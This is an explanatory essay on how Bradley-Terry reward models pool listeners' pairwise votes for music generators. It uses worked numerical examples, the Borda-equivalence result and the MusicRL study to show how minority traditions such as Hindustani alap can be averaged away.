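# Can pairwise-preference reward models represent minority musical traditions?

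## How listeners' votes become a score, and what a community's judgement is

Programs that generate music from a written request (a prompt) have no correct answer to learn from, so their developers ask listeners. A listener hears two clips made for the same prompt and votes for one. From thousands of these votes, developers fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a clip and returns one number predicting how much people will prefer that clip. Developers use these numbers to rank music generators, clean training data and tune generators towards higher-scoring music. They usually base the reward model on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from the 1920s, and usually pool everybody's votes.

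Pooling votes is a problem when listeners do not share a standard. Suppose someone asks a generator for an alap, the slow opening of a performance in Hindustani music, the classical music of northern India. In an alap, the soloist introduces a raga phrase by phrase, without drums or a fixed beat. A raga defines a scale, but also which notes to dwell on, how to approach them and which turns of melody are characteristic. The generator returns two clips. Clip A has a warm, studio-clean sitar over soft strings and drifts pleasantly through the right notes. Clip B sounds thinner, but its phrases develop as the raga requires. Of a hundred voters, eighty choose A. The twenty who choose B include everyone who grew up with Hindustani music, and those voters do not consider A an alap.

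If the fitted score no longer reflects the community's judgement in any form, the cause could be the formula, the mix of people who voted, or the decision to give everyone the same clip. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others.

### The formula

Write each clip's score as r. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two clips with equal scores each win half the time, and as one clip's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 100%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human votes, that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

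To fit the scores, a developer needs a measure of how badly a given set of them accounts for the votes. The standard choice is the logistic loss, which for a single vote is

loss = −log P(winner beats loser).

The less likely a vote is under the scores, the more it adds to the total. Minimising the total means choosing the scores that make the votes people cast most probable.

In the alap example, the best fit puts A's chance at exactly 0.8, so the gap is r_A − r_B = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At that gap, each vote for A adds 0.22 to the loss and each vote for B adds 1.61, for an average of 0.50. The average loss would be higher at a gap of zero (0.69) or a gap of 3 (0.65).

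The twenty dissenting votes keep the gap at 1.39 instead of letting it grow without limit, but they can affect only its size. A hundred like-minded listeners who would each pick A four times in five produce the same gap as eighty who always pick A and twenty who never do.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Elo's rating system, which chess still uses, is closely related. A chess result depends on the two players, whereas a vote between two clips also depends on the listener. The formula has no term for the listener, which is less surprising given its history. Statisticians have since written versions with a term for the judge, which the paper lists among the model's extensions,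 but reward modelling adopted the version without one.

The plain model is also quite rigid. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 8 to 1. For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. This makes the model closely related to the Borda count, an old election rule that ranks candidates by the share of contests they win.

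### From votes to a reward model

Herremans and Roy (2025) describe the standard method for music in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*. Each training example has three parts: the prompt, the clip that won and the clip that lost. A neural network scores both clips, the logistic loss compares the scores, and training adjusts the network until winners tend to score higher. The network learns whatever features of the sound go along with winning, so nobody has to write down what makes music good.

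TuneJury, an open reward model for music, is one such network. According to *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), existing audio models first turn the clip and its prompt into 2,048 numbers, which describe pitch, rhythm, timbre and the match between sound and words. A small network then reduces these to one number. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that this number can be used to pick the best of several clips generated for the same prompt, filter training clips by a threshold, steer a single clip during generation, or serve as the target for further training of the generator.

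The model's input includes nothing about the listener. Anything that affects a vote but is missing from the input is hidden context, and the voter's community is a clear example. Direct preference optimisation, which Herremans and Roy also describe, leaves this context hidden too. It tunes the generator directly on the votes, without a separate reward model, but its loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss, with the score written in terms of the generator's own probabilities.

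### Clips, systems and ratings

Public leaderboards use the same formula to score whole systems. Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, does this, and the same scheme works for music generators. Each system gets one score across all the prompts visitors typed, so the score averages over kinds of music as well as over people. If one vote in fifty concerns Hindustani music, a generator that lost every one of those votes would lose at most two percentage points of its win rate, and could still rank first while being useless for an alap.

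A reward model scores individual clips, so it could in principle give the bad alap a low score, but it has less direct evidence for each score than a leaderboard does. A leaderboard has a handful of systems and a great many votes on each, so someone could work out its scores by counting. In a large collection of votes on clips, a given clip may turn up only once or twice, and a developer also wants scores for clips that nobody has heard yet. The model therefore has to extrapolate from sound. It scores an unheard alap by its resemblance to clips in the training data and how listeners voted on those clips. When the training data include little Hindustani music, the most similar clips may be film scores and meditation tracks.

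Votes also differ from ratings, where a listener gives a single clip a mark from 1 to 5. A rating records how good the listener thought the clip was, so two bad alaps can both get a 1. In a vote one of them has to win, unless the page offers a tie button, and Lambert stresses that the winner is only better than the alternative on offer, which may have been poor. However, people use rating scales differently, so one listener's 3 is another's 4. A developer can turn ratings into votes by letting the higher-rated clip win, but can't turn votes back into ratings, because votes don't record how good the listener thought each clip was.

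Because the scores have no fixed level and listeners normally compare two clips for the same prompt, the votes cannot settle how alaps compare with pop songs. Adding ten points to every alap score and none to the pop scores would not change any predicted vote. If a developer filters a mixed library with a single threshold, how much Hindustani music remains depends on how the network happens to extrapolate between alaps and pop songs.

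### What a vote can mean

A listener asked "which clip do you prefer?" might choose the one they like more, the one that is better made, or the one that really is what the prompt asked for. Most voters in the alap example probably chose by liking or workmanship, and some didn't know what an alap is, so they couldn't have judged whether a clip was one. The listeners who know the tradition may have voted on whether each clip was an alap, and one of them might enjoy clip A but vote against it. The data don't record which criterion any of the hundred voters used.

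Research on music generators has mostly not separated these. In their 2025 review, *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, Lerch, Arthur and colleagues observe that researchers perhaps most often say they measure aesthetic quality, but usually measure only how much a listener likes the music or finds it interesting. They distinguish whether music moves a listener, whether it pleases, and whether it is beautiful or coherent by the standards of its style, which a single question about liking does not separate. They add that people inside a culture may value different things in its music than outsiders do, and that musical expertise changes such judgements. They also warn that an inexperienced listener may mistake the quality of a recording for the quality of the music. That mistake alone could explain many of clip A's eighty votes.

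Whether music belongs to a tradition is the hardest of these to pin down. In *Authenticity as authentication*, the musicologist Allan Moore (2002) thought critics were dropping the notion of authenticity too early. He argued that listeners ascribe authenticity to music, and that an analyst will not find it in the sound alone. He therefore asked whom listeners are authenticating. They may credit performers with speaking sincerely for themselves, feel that the music truly represents them as an audience, or credit performers with faithfully carrying on the music of others, as when a singer persuades a folk audience that a song comes from an older tradition. Moore worked mainly on rock and folk but meant the scheme to apply wherever listeners ask whether a musical utterance is sincere. The judgement that matters for the alap, that a piece of music properly belongs to a tradition, is closest to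 the third case.

A reward model can be wrong about authenticity even if authenticity is something listeners ascribe. How the listeners of a particular community would judge a particular clip is a matter of fact, and a score that follows the eighty may predict the judgement of the twenty badly. Moore's account does rule out labelling a clip "authentic" without specifying according to whom. It also suggests a limit to what a score can predict. If a listener rejects every machine-made alap because it has no performer, no score computed from audio could match that judgement.

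Liking and belonging are not independent, either. The Kalash, a small people of north-western Pakistan, have a ritual dance song with drones in tight chromatic clusters, which Western listeners tend to hear as harsh. *Harmonic organisation conveys both universal and culture-specific cues for emotional expression* reports that Kalash listeners favoured this harmonisation style, and suggests this was because they recognised it as Kalash music. Recognition may be a good part of an insider's pleasure, which would make liking and belonging hard to separate even in a questionnaire that asks about both.

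### How far musical preferences differ between societies

All of this matters because people around the world differ in what music they like, even though they seem to hear it in much the same way. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence of this difference in liking. In its experiment, 28 non-musicians in Boston and 31 Tsimane' rated how pleasant they found pairs of notes played together. The Tsimane' are an Amazonian society in Bolivia whose villages have no electricity and who rarely make music in groups. Some of the pairs were consonant to Western ears, such as the octave and the fifth, and others were dissonant, such as the tritone.

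The Bostonians clearly preferred the consonant pairs, with a large average difference in ratings of 1.21 standard deviations. Among the Tsimane' the difference was 0.10, which was indistinguishable from zero. When sung notes replaced synthetic ones, the figures were 0.65 for the Bostonians and 0.02 for the Tsimane'. The Tsimane' had understood the task, since they preferred laughter to gasps and smooth tones to rough ones, and their preference for smooth tones was stronger than the Bostonians'. In a separate test, both groups were more likely to mistake a consonant pair for a single sound. So the two groups shared at least some of the same auditory processing but differed in what they enjoyed. The samples are small, and an isolated pair of notes is very different from a piece of music, although McPherson and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results with harmonies built from Tsimane'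 melodies.

Musical judgements also differ among listeners outside remote villages. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* finds that Western and Japanese listeners judge consonance much alike, but Western and Indian listeners do not. A larger study suggests that people may disagree more about melody than about harmony. In *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries, who scored the pleasantness of shapes, curves, colours and pairs of notes from 1 to 7. When the two notes sounded together, people in different countries agreed well on which intervals were pleasant, with an average correlation of 0.78. When the same notes came one after the other, the correlation fell to 0.38. The lower correlation is more worrying for traditions like Hindustani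 music or Irish dance tunes, which rest on melody much more than on chords. But people within a single country also gave inconsistent answers about melody, so some of the apparent disagreement between countries must be noise or personal taste.

However, there is strong evidence that cultures are not sealed off from each other emotionally. Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions*, asked 124,394 people in 189 countries what they felt while listening to Western popular songs and to songs from mostly small-scale societies. Differences in how positive or negative people felt were greater within countries than between them, by 12 to 1 for the popular songs and 33 to 1 for the others.

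This is weaker evidence against the twenty alap listeners than it might appear. The participants reported feelings, and a listener can find clip A soothing and still deny that it is an alap. They also all took part in English. More importantly, nearly all of them were outsiders to the small-scale songs, and agreement was highest for those songs. The median correlation between countries for positive or negative feeling was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for the popular songs. Agreement among outsiders is little evidence that insiders would agree with them. Yurdum and colleagues speculate that cultural differences may shrink when all listeners are equally unfamiliar with the music, and note that earlier studies found differences mainly where one group knew the tradition. The small-scale songs were also of kinds found worldwide, such as lullabies and dance songs, which may have made agreement easier.

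The study does undermine the use of country as a stand-in for musical culture. *Musical consonance* (2025), a research review, cautions against this too, because streaming has blurred national boundaries and a pop listener may have quite different tonal preferences from a jazz or metal listener in the same country. A listener community is better understood as people who share a musical tradition and its standards of judgement. By that definition, a sitar player in Rotterdam may belong to the alap's community while a student in Delhi who was raised on film songs may not. A developer who records only each voter's country, and groups the votes that way, could find hardly any difference between groups and wrongly conclude that there was no minority to represent.

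### Where a minority judgement can disappear

A community's judgement can be lost while the developer is collecting votes, and no formula applied afterwards can recover it. Perhaps no Hindustani listeners took part, or those who did rarely heard Hindustani clips. They may have heard a pair in which both clips were wrong and had no way to say so. Or the page may have asked which clip they liked, so their votes recorded what they liked rather than what they judged correct.

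Fitting the score can also hide insiders' preferences. Their votes are in the data, but a pooled score reflects them only as a smaller gap between A and B, with no record of who preferred which. The network adds a difficulty that the formula does not have. If its 2,048 numbers are nearly the same for a correct phrase of the raga and a botched one, it could not learn the distinction even from a unanimous panel of Hindustani musicians.

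A score gap of 1.39 reflects 80% of voters preferring clip A and 20% preferring the other, but a system that always returns the higher-scoring clip gives everyone A. Perfect data on each community's preferences would not change this if one clip had to serve them all. Recruiting more Hindustani listeners supplies missing data, and labelling votes by community lets the model keep separate scores, but someone still has to decide whose score counts when the system can return only one clip.

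## A divided audience worked through in numbers

The prompt again asks for an alap, but this time there are three clips, with new labels. Clip A is idiomatic. Clip B is a polished fusion piece with a sitar in it. Clip C is a compromise, with roughly correct phrases and heavy production. Eighty per cent of listeners rank them B, C, A from best to worst. The other 20% know the tradition and rank them A, C, B. Everyone votes on every pair in line with their ranking.

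B then wins 80% of the vote against A and 80% against C, and C wins 80% against A. A clip's Borda score is its average vote share against the other clips, so B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.2. C scores 0.5, the average of 20% against B and 80% against A.

Now fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same votes. Only differences between scores matter, so C can sit at zero, and the symmetry of the example puts B as far above C as A is below it. Call that distance s. At the best fit, the wins the model predicts for B add up to the wins B actually had:

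1 / (1 + exp(−s)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)) = 0.8 + 0.8.

The solution is s ≈ 0.97, so B scores +0.97, C scores 0 and A scores −0.97.

| Contest | Share of actual votes | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 80% | 87% |
| B against C | 80% | 73% |
| C against A | 80% | 73% |

The fit predicts that A beats B about 13% of the time, though 20% of listeners voted for A. No three scores could match all the votes, because two steps with odds of 4 to 1 each imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, across both. The model matches each clip's average win rate but gets the prediction for every pair wrong. If listeners had heard only A and B, the gap between their scores would have been 1.39, as in the two-clip example, and the prediction would have been exactly 20%. Adding C widened the gap to 1.94, even though no listener changed their mind about A or B.

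The stretch matters once a developer tunes a generator on the scores. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard idealised account, in which tuning multiplies each clip's original probability by exp(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring clips. If the generator initially makes the three clips equally often, then after tuning at β = 1 it makes B 66% of the time, C 25% and A 9%. At β = 3 it makes A less than once in 300 tries, although a fifth of the audience wanted it.

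### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The fitted order matches the Borda order here, and it always will if each clip can take any score and listeners compare all pairs equally often.

1. Write V(x, y) for the share of votes that clip x wins against clip y, and S(d) for the Bradley-Terry chance of winning at a gap of d, so S(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The average loss on this pair is −V(x, y) log S(r_x − r_y) − V(y, x) log S(r_y − r_x). If r_x rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate S(r_x − r_y) − V(x, y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share.

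2. At the best fit, these rates must cancel out over all of x's opponents, since otherwise moving r_x would lower the loss. So the sum of S(r_x − r_y) over the opponents equals the sum of V(x, y). Each clip's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

3. Add to both sides an imaginary contest of x against itself, counted as half a win. With m clips, the left side divided by m is now f(r_x), where f(t) is the average of S(t − r_y) over all m clips. The function f is the same for every clip, which is what the imaginary contest was for, and it rises with t because every term in it does. The right side divided by m is ((m − 1) × Borda score + ½) / m, which rises with the Borda score. So the clip with the higher Borda score has the higher fitted score, and the reverse.

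In the example, f comes to 0.7 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for A.

If a clip wins every vote, no finite score is high enough for it, so no best fit exists. To prevent this, developers usually add a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the penalty adds one term to the balance in step 2, proportional to the clip's own score. That term also rises with the score, so the order is unaffected.

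Halpern and colleagues trace the history of this result. The balance of predicted and actual wins appears in the original papers by Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry. Lester Ford found it independently in 1957, and others restated it in 1969 and 1983. All of them assumed that the contest results came from a Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues find the version closest to today's in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied it to reward models trained on people who disagree. Dropping the old assumption makes the theorem useful for music, because it then describes the fitted model even for an audience split 80 to 20, which does not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

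### Firm dissenters and hesitant listeners

With three clips, as with two, like-minded but hesitant listeners can produce the same votes as a split audience. This happens if each of them picks B over C, B over A and C over A four times in five, and picks the other clip by mistake the fifth time. Giving everyone clip B would suit the hesitant audience but would fail a fifth of the split audience every time.

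No method that uses only the pooled shares can tell these audiences apart. The poor fit is a limited clue, since under the Bradley-Terry formula B would have received 94% against A. It shows that the formula is wrong about these listeners, but not that they fall into two camps.

Two votes from each listener would distinguish the split audience from the hesitant one. If each listener chooses between A and B, then between A and C, and the two answers are kept together, 20% of the split audience choose A both times, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the hesitant listeners, whose slips are independent. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two per person can, under mild conditions, reveal which types of voter are present and in what proportions. An anonymous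 voter number takes almost no space to store, and discarding it removes the evidence that a minority exists.

The voter's community is only one kind of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who introduced the term, also include the criterion a person applied and momentary lapses of judgement. A vote on an alap can involve all three at once.

Siththaranjan and colleagues open with an example that has the same proportions. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its users' votes, and most of the users come from well-off families. These users vote down information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, because it is no use to them, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains a little convenience while poorer students lose something they badly needed, but the votes don't record how much each voter cared. The researchers prove that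 no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from such votes, however many there are. They propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a spread of scores for each item instead of a single score.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Pooling is not majority rule, though the two have looked alike so far. Suppose that in a different audience, 55% of listeners rank the same three clips B, A, C and 45% rank them A, C, B. B is the majority's first choice and beats each of the other clips with 55% of the vote, so any ordinary notion of majority rule picks B.

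A has the highest Borda score. It takes 45% of the votes against B and all of them against C, for an average of 0.725, while B averages 0.55 and C 0.225. If B's fitted score is set at zero, A's is about +0.53 and C's about −0.99. The model therefore predicts that A would beat B 63% of the time, although A received only 45% of the votes against B.

If C is removed, B beats A by 55% to 45%. C had no chance of coming first, but including it makes A the winner. A does well because every listener ranks it first or second, whereas 45% rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptance over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that it favours bland candidates over distinctive ones.

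Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained model. They invented a set of items numbered from 0 to 1. Every voter valued each item below 0.8 at its number, while half the voters valued items from 0.8 upwards at double their number and the other half valued them at nothing. Each item's average value was still its number, but the learned scores followed the Borda scores. An item at 0.9, which half the voters loved, has the same Borda score as an item at 0.4, to which nobody objected. Music that insiders prize and outsiders cannot stand is like the item at 0.9.

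The choice of test clips helped the idiomatic clip in the 55/45 example, and it can help the favorite of a much smaller minority too. In the audience split 80 to 20, with only A and B on offer, A has a Borda score of 0.2. Suppose four scratchy student recordings of real alaps are added. The majority likes them even less than A, while the insiders rank them below A but above the fusion piece. A now wins 20% against B and 100% against each of the four, which averages 0.84. B stays at 0.8 and drops to second place. The choice of test clips can therefore outweigh a majority of four to one, even if nobody intends it to.

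Voters can also manipulate the result. In the 55/45 example, suppose the majority always votes for C over A, despite preferring A. A falls to 0.45, C rises to 0.5, and B wins with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this weakness, which voting theorists have long known about in the Borda count. Anonymous listeners on a website would need some organisation to do this, so it is probably a smaller worry for music than the choice of clips.

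### Near-duplicate clips

The four student recordings could have been four takes of the same performance, which makes the problem worse because a generator can easily produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to give the same few answers in many wordings, so the number of versions of an answer reflects the generator more than anyone's preferences. Music generators presumably also produce many versions of the same groove or string pad.

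In the example of the 55/45 audience, A led B by 0.725 to 0.55, but adding near-copies of B can reverse that ranking. If listeners treat each copy as they treated the original and split evenly between copies, each copy adds a contest that A loses 45 to 55. With eight versions of B, including the original, each ties with A at 0.51. A ninth version puts them all ahead of A.

Procaccia and colleagues prove in general that the standard fit is not robust to such additions. They also demonstrated this with a language model, which wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies, it scored descriptions about art highest.

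Their remedy is to weight each candidate by how much of the space of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other candidate. For example, in a square with sides of length 1, candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. In the Paris test, the scores from this weighted fit stayed roughly the same when copies were added. In the music example, the nine versions of B would share roughly one clip's weight, and A would again rank ahead of B.

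Procaccia and colleagues say that the Paris test is a single constructed case and doesn't show how often near-copies distort real data. A further difficulty for music is that someone has to supply the measure of distance between clips that the weights depend on. If that measure mostly reflects instrument and recording quality, a correct alap and a botched one on the same sitar count as duplicates, and the fit gives less weight to the votes on both. An idiomatic clip that sounds like nothing else in the collection would gain weight. In either case the method reweights clips, not listeners, so a 20% minority still has 20% of the votes in each contest.

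### Majority labels

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent systems that work this way. If the whole 80/20 audience votes on every pair, the training data show only that B beats C, B beats A, and C beats A. An audience split 51 to 49 along the same lines would produce the same data. In the pooled fit, the dissenters' votes at least made the gap smaller, but keeping only majority labels removes those votes before training begins.

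In practice only a handful of people hear each pair, so insiders will sometimes outnumber the rest by chance. With three voters per pair drawn at random from the 80/20 audience, the insiders' choice becomes the label 10% of the time. With five voters, it does so 6% of the time. Paying for more votes per pair therefore reduces the share of labels that match the insiders' choice.

The theorem still applies to such labels. When every share of the vote is either 0 or 1, a clip's average share is the fraction of its contests that it won. Ranking candidates by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the 55/45 example, B wins two contests, A one and C none, so B comes first whether or not C is there. Majority labels therefore turn pooling into majority rule and remove C's odd influence in this case. But the gaps between the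 scores no longer mean anything. Because the labels contain no dissenting votes, the scores keep moving apart until the penalty on large scores, or the end of training, stops them.

### How a score can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone ranks clip x above clip y, x must have the higher Borda score. It wins every comparison with y, and anyone who prefers y to some other clip also prefers x to that clip. So an unrestricted fit always meets the minimal requirement of preserving unanimous preferences.

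A real reward model cannot score each clip independently, because it computes scores from features of the sound. Raising one clip's score also moves the scores of other clips that share those features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restriction is enough to break the guarantee when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper's construction can be worked through with the 80/20 audience.

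Let the two features be production gloss and recording clarity. B has gloss 2 and clarity 1, C has 1 and 1, and A has 0 and 0. The majority likes both features equally, so it values B at 3, C at 2 and A at 0. The insiders care only about gloss and want less of it, so they value A at 0, C at −1 and B at −2. These are the same rankings as before. The best-fitting weights are 0.97 for gloss and zero for clarity, because gloss alone reproduces the ideal gaps between the three clips.

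Each clip now gets a second take. The second takes of B and C are identical to the originals. A's second take, A′, has slightly less gloss (−0.05) and slightly more clarity (0.10). The majority and the insiders both value A′ at 0.05 and A at 0, so every listener votes for A′ over A. Fitting the model to all six clips changes the weights to about 0.88 for gloss and 0.16 for clarity. The model then scores A′ at −0.03 and A at 0, so it ranks A higher even though every listener voted for A′.

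Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Where listeners disagree, a large gap between two scores raises the loss because it makes some listeners' votes very improbable. Disagreement therefore limits the weights. Within that limit, the fit favors the comparisons that lower the loss most, which are those that come up often or involve large differences in features. A and A′ are one pair among many, and their features hardly differ, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

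More flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and to networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They conjecture that it holds for deeper networks too. They also found that weighted-sum scores respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all the differences have the same length. Votes on whatever prompts visitors type don't meet these conditions.

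Others have changed the fitting method instead. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that preserves unanimous preferences even when scores are weighted sums. They also showed that no such rule can do this if it uses only the majority's preferred clip in each pair, so training on majority labels doesn't solve the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real data.

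The impossibility proofs all construct a bad case without showing how common such cases are, and large audiences are rarely unanimous. The mechanism behind the failure is more worrying than the theorem. If a correct phrase of a raga and a botched one differ only slightly in the features that a model like TuneJury uses, and few of the votes concern alaps, telling the phrases apart would barely improve the model's fit. The model could then rank them wrongly even if every listener who noticed the difference agreed on which was better.

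### Averaging only over what the model is not told

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require a single ranking for everybody. If the model receives the listener's community along with the clip, and can score each clip separately for each community, the total loss is one sum over the insiders' votes plus another over everyone else's. No score appears in both sums, so the developer is in effect fitting two models. By the theorem, one ranks the clips A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A.

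The community label can be imperfect and still put A ahead of B among insiders. If 70% of the people labeled as insiders know the tradition, A has a Borda score of 0.7 within that group and B has 0.3. The model still averages over any differences the label misses, here between those people and the 30% who are mislabeled. A network also separates the communities less cleanly than free scores do, because the communities share most of its weights, and a small group's votes affect those weights only alongside everyone else's.

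An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows opposite tastes surviving in this way. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters compared chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on all the data, using the standard method each time. They then tested the models on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the pooled model 25.1%. The hidden context here was the question the raters had in mind. If a developer kept votes on whether a listener likes a clip separate from votes on whether it is an alap, models trained on the two sets could differ in the same way.

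The model can also rank clips differently without any information about listeners. Because the prompt is part of its input, a clip can have one score for "an alap" and another for "relaxing sitar music". If only insiders vote on the first prompt and anybody can vote on the second, the model can rank the same three clips A, C, B for the first prompt and B, C, A for the second.

The insiders' choice could win even if other listeners voted on the same prompt. In this example A's Borda score equals the insiders' share of the votes on that prompt, so A wins if they cast more than half. If 200 insiders vote 30 times each and 5,000 other listeners vote once each, the insiders are 4% of the voters but cast 55% of the votes, and A, the idiomatic clip, comes first. This time the score averages away the other listeners' preference, and anyone who typed "alap" hoping for something soothing gets the thin-sounding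 sitar.

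## MusicRL: 300,000 user votes fitted with one score

In May 2023 Google opened MusicLM, its text-to-music generator, to people who signed up for an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen. The app generated two versions of the music for each prompt. In the launch announcement, *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) invited users to give a trophy to the version they liked better and said this would help improve the model.

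*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to 300,000 user votes and tuned MusicLM to score well on it. As far as the team knew, nobody had tuned a music generator on human feedback before. MusicLM is now dated, but Herremans and Roy (2025) still described the votes as the largest known collection of their kind. The collection is private, so outsiders can't look up how people voted on, say, sitar prompts.

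### Two clips and an optional trophy

A user typed a prompt or picked a suggested one and got two 20-second clips. They could give a trophy to one clip or to neither. Google gave no instructions for awarding it because the researchers wanted to capture users' overall taste and thought instructions would steer them towards particular musical attributes. The researchers kept only votes from users who had listened to both clips.

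Awarding trophies is a sensible way to find out what people like, but a poor way to find out whether a clip is an alap, since nobody recorded what each trophy was for. Twenty seconds is also very little time to introduce a raga phrase by phrase, as an alap does. Because the trophy was optional, listeners could reject both clips, which a forced choice does not allow. But those rejections had no effect on the score, because a Bradley-Terry model learns only from pairs with a winner.

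### What the score picked up

Cideron and colleagues started training the reward model from MusicLM's weights, because a version trained from scratch did no better than chance. They trained it on 285,000 votes and tested it on the other 15,000. In 60% of the test pairs, it gave the higher score to the clip the user had voted for.

To find out what users had been listening for, Cideron and colleagues tried two simpler predictors on the same test votes. One chose the clip that better matched the prompt according to MuLan, a network trained to relate music to text, and agreed with 51.6% of the votes. The other chose the clip with the better sound quality, as estimated by a network they had trained on 5,000 clips rated for acoustic quality alone, and agreed with 53.3%. Retraining the reward model without the prompt hardly changed its accuracy, but shortening the clips to five seconds or less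 reduced it to 56%. The researchers concluded that users were responding to something in the music beyond its sound quality and its match to the text.

The 51.6% figure reflects MuLan's limits as well as the users' priorities, so it may be less discouraging than it looks for alap, where the question is whether a clip matches the prompt. If MuLan can't tell an alap from a sitar over soft strings, its scores won't reflect votes based on that difference. The two clips in a pair also came from the same generator and prompt, so they may often have matched the prompt about equally well.

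The experiment without the prompt gives stronger evidence, because the model predicted votes just as well on average. The prompt should matter if a clip can be good relaxing sitar music but a bad alap. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for music reward models, found a similar pattern in more recent votes, where predicted musicality far outweighed predicted match to the text.

All these figures are averages, and as with a leaderboard's win rates, a small community's votes barely affect them.

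### Inconsistent listeners or divided ones

Before tuning the generator, members of the MusicRL team listened to 156 pairs from the user data and picked the clip they preferred in each. They agreed with the users 60% of the time, the same rate as the reward model. Cideron and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 73% to 77% on an OpenAI dataset of text summaries, and take the difference as a sign of how subjective musical judgement is.

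"Subjective" could mean that individual listeners are inconsistent and might well choose differently if they heard the same pair again, or that they are consistent but disagree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of listeners reliably favour one clip and 40% reliably favour the other. A pooled score ranks the two clips the same way for every listener, so it can match at most 60% of the votes. A bigger network or more votes wouldn't raise that limit, but a score that took the listener as an input could reach 100%.

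Suppose instead that all listeners share the same preference on each pair but vote for it only 60% of the time. The pooled score again predicts at most 60% of votes correctly, and so does a score that also uses the listener's identity.

Anonymous votes can't show whether listeners are divided or indifferent, just as they can't distinguish the split and hesitant audiences in the three-clip example. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add a third audience that fits that example equally well, in which 20% of listeners prefer the first clip and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random. They prove that for any two audiences that produce the same anonymous votes, every test based on those votes will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Yet separate scores would help only divided listeners. With indifferent ones, it makes more sense to ask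 further questions or let them decline to choose.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Without information about the voters, no method that learns by minimising a loss over the votes, as reward models do, can reliably estimate how much different types of user disagree about a pair, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that extra assumptions about how tastes vary might make it possible to identify the types.

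MusicRL's reward model received only prompts and clips, with no record of which votes came from the same person, which could help to separate these audiences. Google required users to sign up, so it could presumably have supplied this information. Each person may have cast too few votes for it to help much, though. Cideron and colleagues mention feedback from "hundreds of thousands of users", and even if only 200,000 people cast the 300,000 votes, the average would be 1.5 each.

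Research suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) asked people of similar age and musical background to judge how similar songs were, then repeated the test two weeks later. Participants agreed more with their own earlier judgments than with each other's, so some of the disagreement was stable even among similar people. But their mood also affected how consistent they were. Judging similarity isn't the same as choosing a favourite, so this is only indirect evidence about the trophies.

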